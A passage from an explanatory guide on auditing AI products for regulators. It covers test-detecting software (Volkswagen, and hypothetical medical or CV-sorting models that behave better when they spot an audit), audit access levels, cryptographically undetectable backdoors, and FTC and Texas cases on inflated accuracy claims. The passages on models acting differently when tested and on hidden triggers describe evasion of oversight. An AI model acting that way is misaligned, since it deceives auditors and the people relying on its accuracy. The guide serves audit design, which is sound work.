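A programmer can make the software around the network detect a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that turned on the full emissions controls when it detected the conditions of an official emissions test. In 2015, US regulators reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Skin-lesion software could similarly detect an authority's account or an unusual batch of 100 melanomas, and send those photographs to a slower, better model. An official could make detection much harder by buying the product under a cover identity and mixing test photographs with ordinary ones.

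To test CV-sorting software built on a language model for discrimination, an official might submit 200 CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the model receives several together, it could detect the pattern and treat the names more evenly than it would in real use. The official should therefore submit the CVs separately, vary their wording and compare the results with logs from real applicants.

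### How much access a regulator needs

An official with black-box access can send inputs and collect outputs but can't examine the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough. With white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for failures far more efficiently and study what causes them. The paper also argues that auditors should get training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

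Providers object that weights and data are trade secrets and that each additional copy could be stolen. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. The AI Act partly accommodates both positions. Authorities get the data and documents first. Access to source code is a last resort, as is a notified body's access to the trained model.

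That order makes sense for checking a declared sensitivity. An auditor needs labelled cases to measure sensitivity, such as 300 well-labelled new melanomas, but doesn't need the weights. The training data are also more useful than the weights for finding test cases that leaked into training. Deeper access matters more once the retest has failed, or when nobody has enough cases. An auditor with the weights could then check, for example, whether the network responds to rulers in the images.

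Even with full access to a model, an authority can't guarantee that it contains no hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can add to any classifier a hidden trigger that no efficient black-box test will find. For some types of model, the trigger stays hidden even from an auditor with the weights. Such sabotage is, however, an unlikely explanation for missed melanomas.

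### Accuracy claims that regulators have challenged

The high-risk rules are still about a year from applying, so the clearest precedents are American cases based on consumer law. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found it only 53% accurate. Workado had said it developed the model on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the model was built to classify academic writing.

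The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such products without competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and send the FTC compliance reports. US advertisers need a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, so the FTC could challenge the 98% accuracy claim without establishing the software's exact accuracy. An EU authority could make a similar argument based on the duty to document testing.

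A small test can expose an exaggeration that large. Software that was right 98% of the time would make three or more mistakes on 20 texts less than 1% of the time, while software that is right 53% of the time would almost certainly make that many. Twenty well-chosen texts would therefore have been enough to refute Workado's claim. Smaller differences are harder to detect, and even a retest with 300 melanomas misses a fall from 90% to 85% about one time in five.

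Checking claims of extremely low error rates requires very large samples. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination", meaning a serious invented statement, per 100,000. The attorney general considered the figures likely inaccurate, while the company denied wrongdoing. If the rate is counted per summary, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support it with 95% confidence. Under the settlement, the company has to disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric it advertises.
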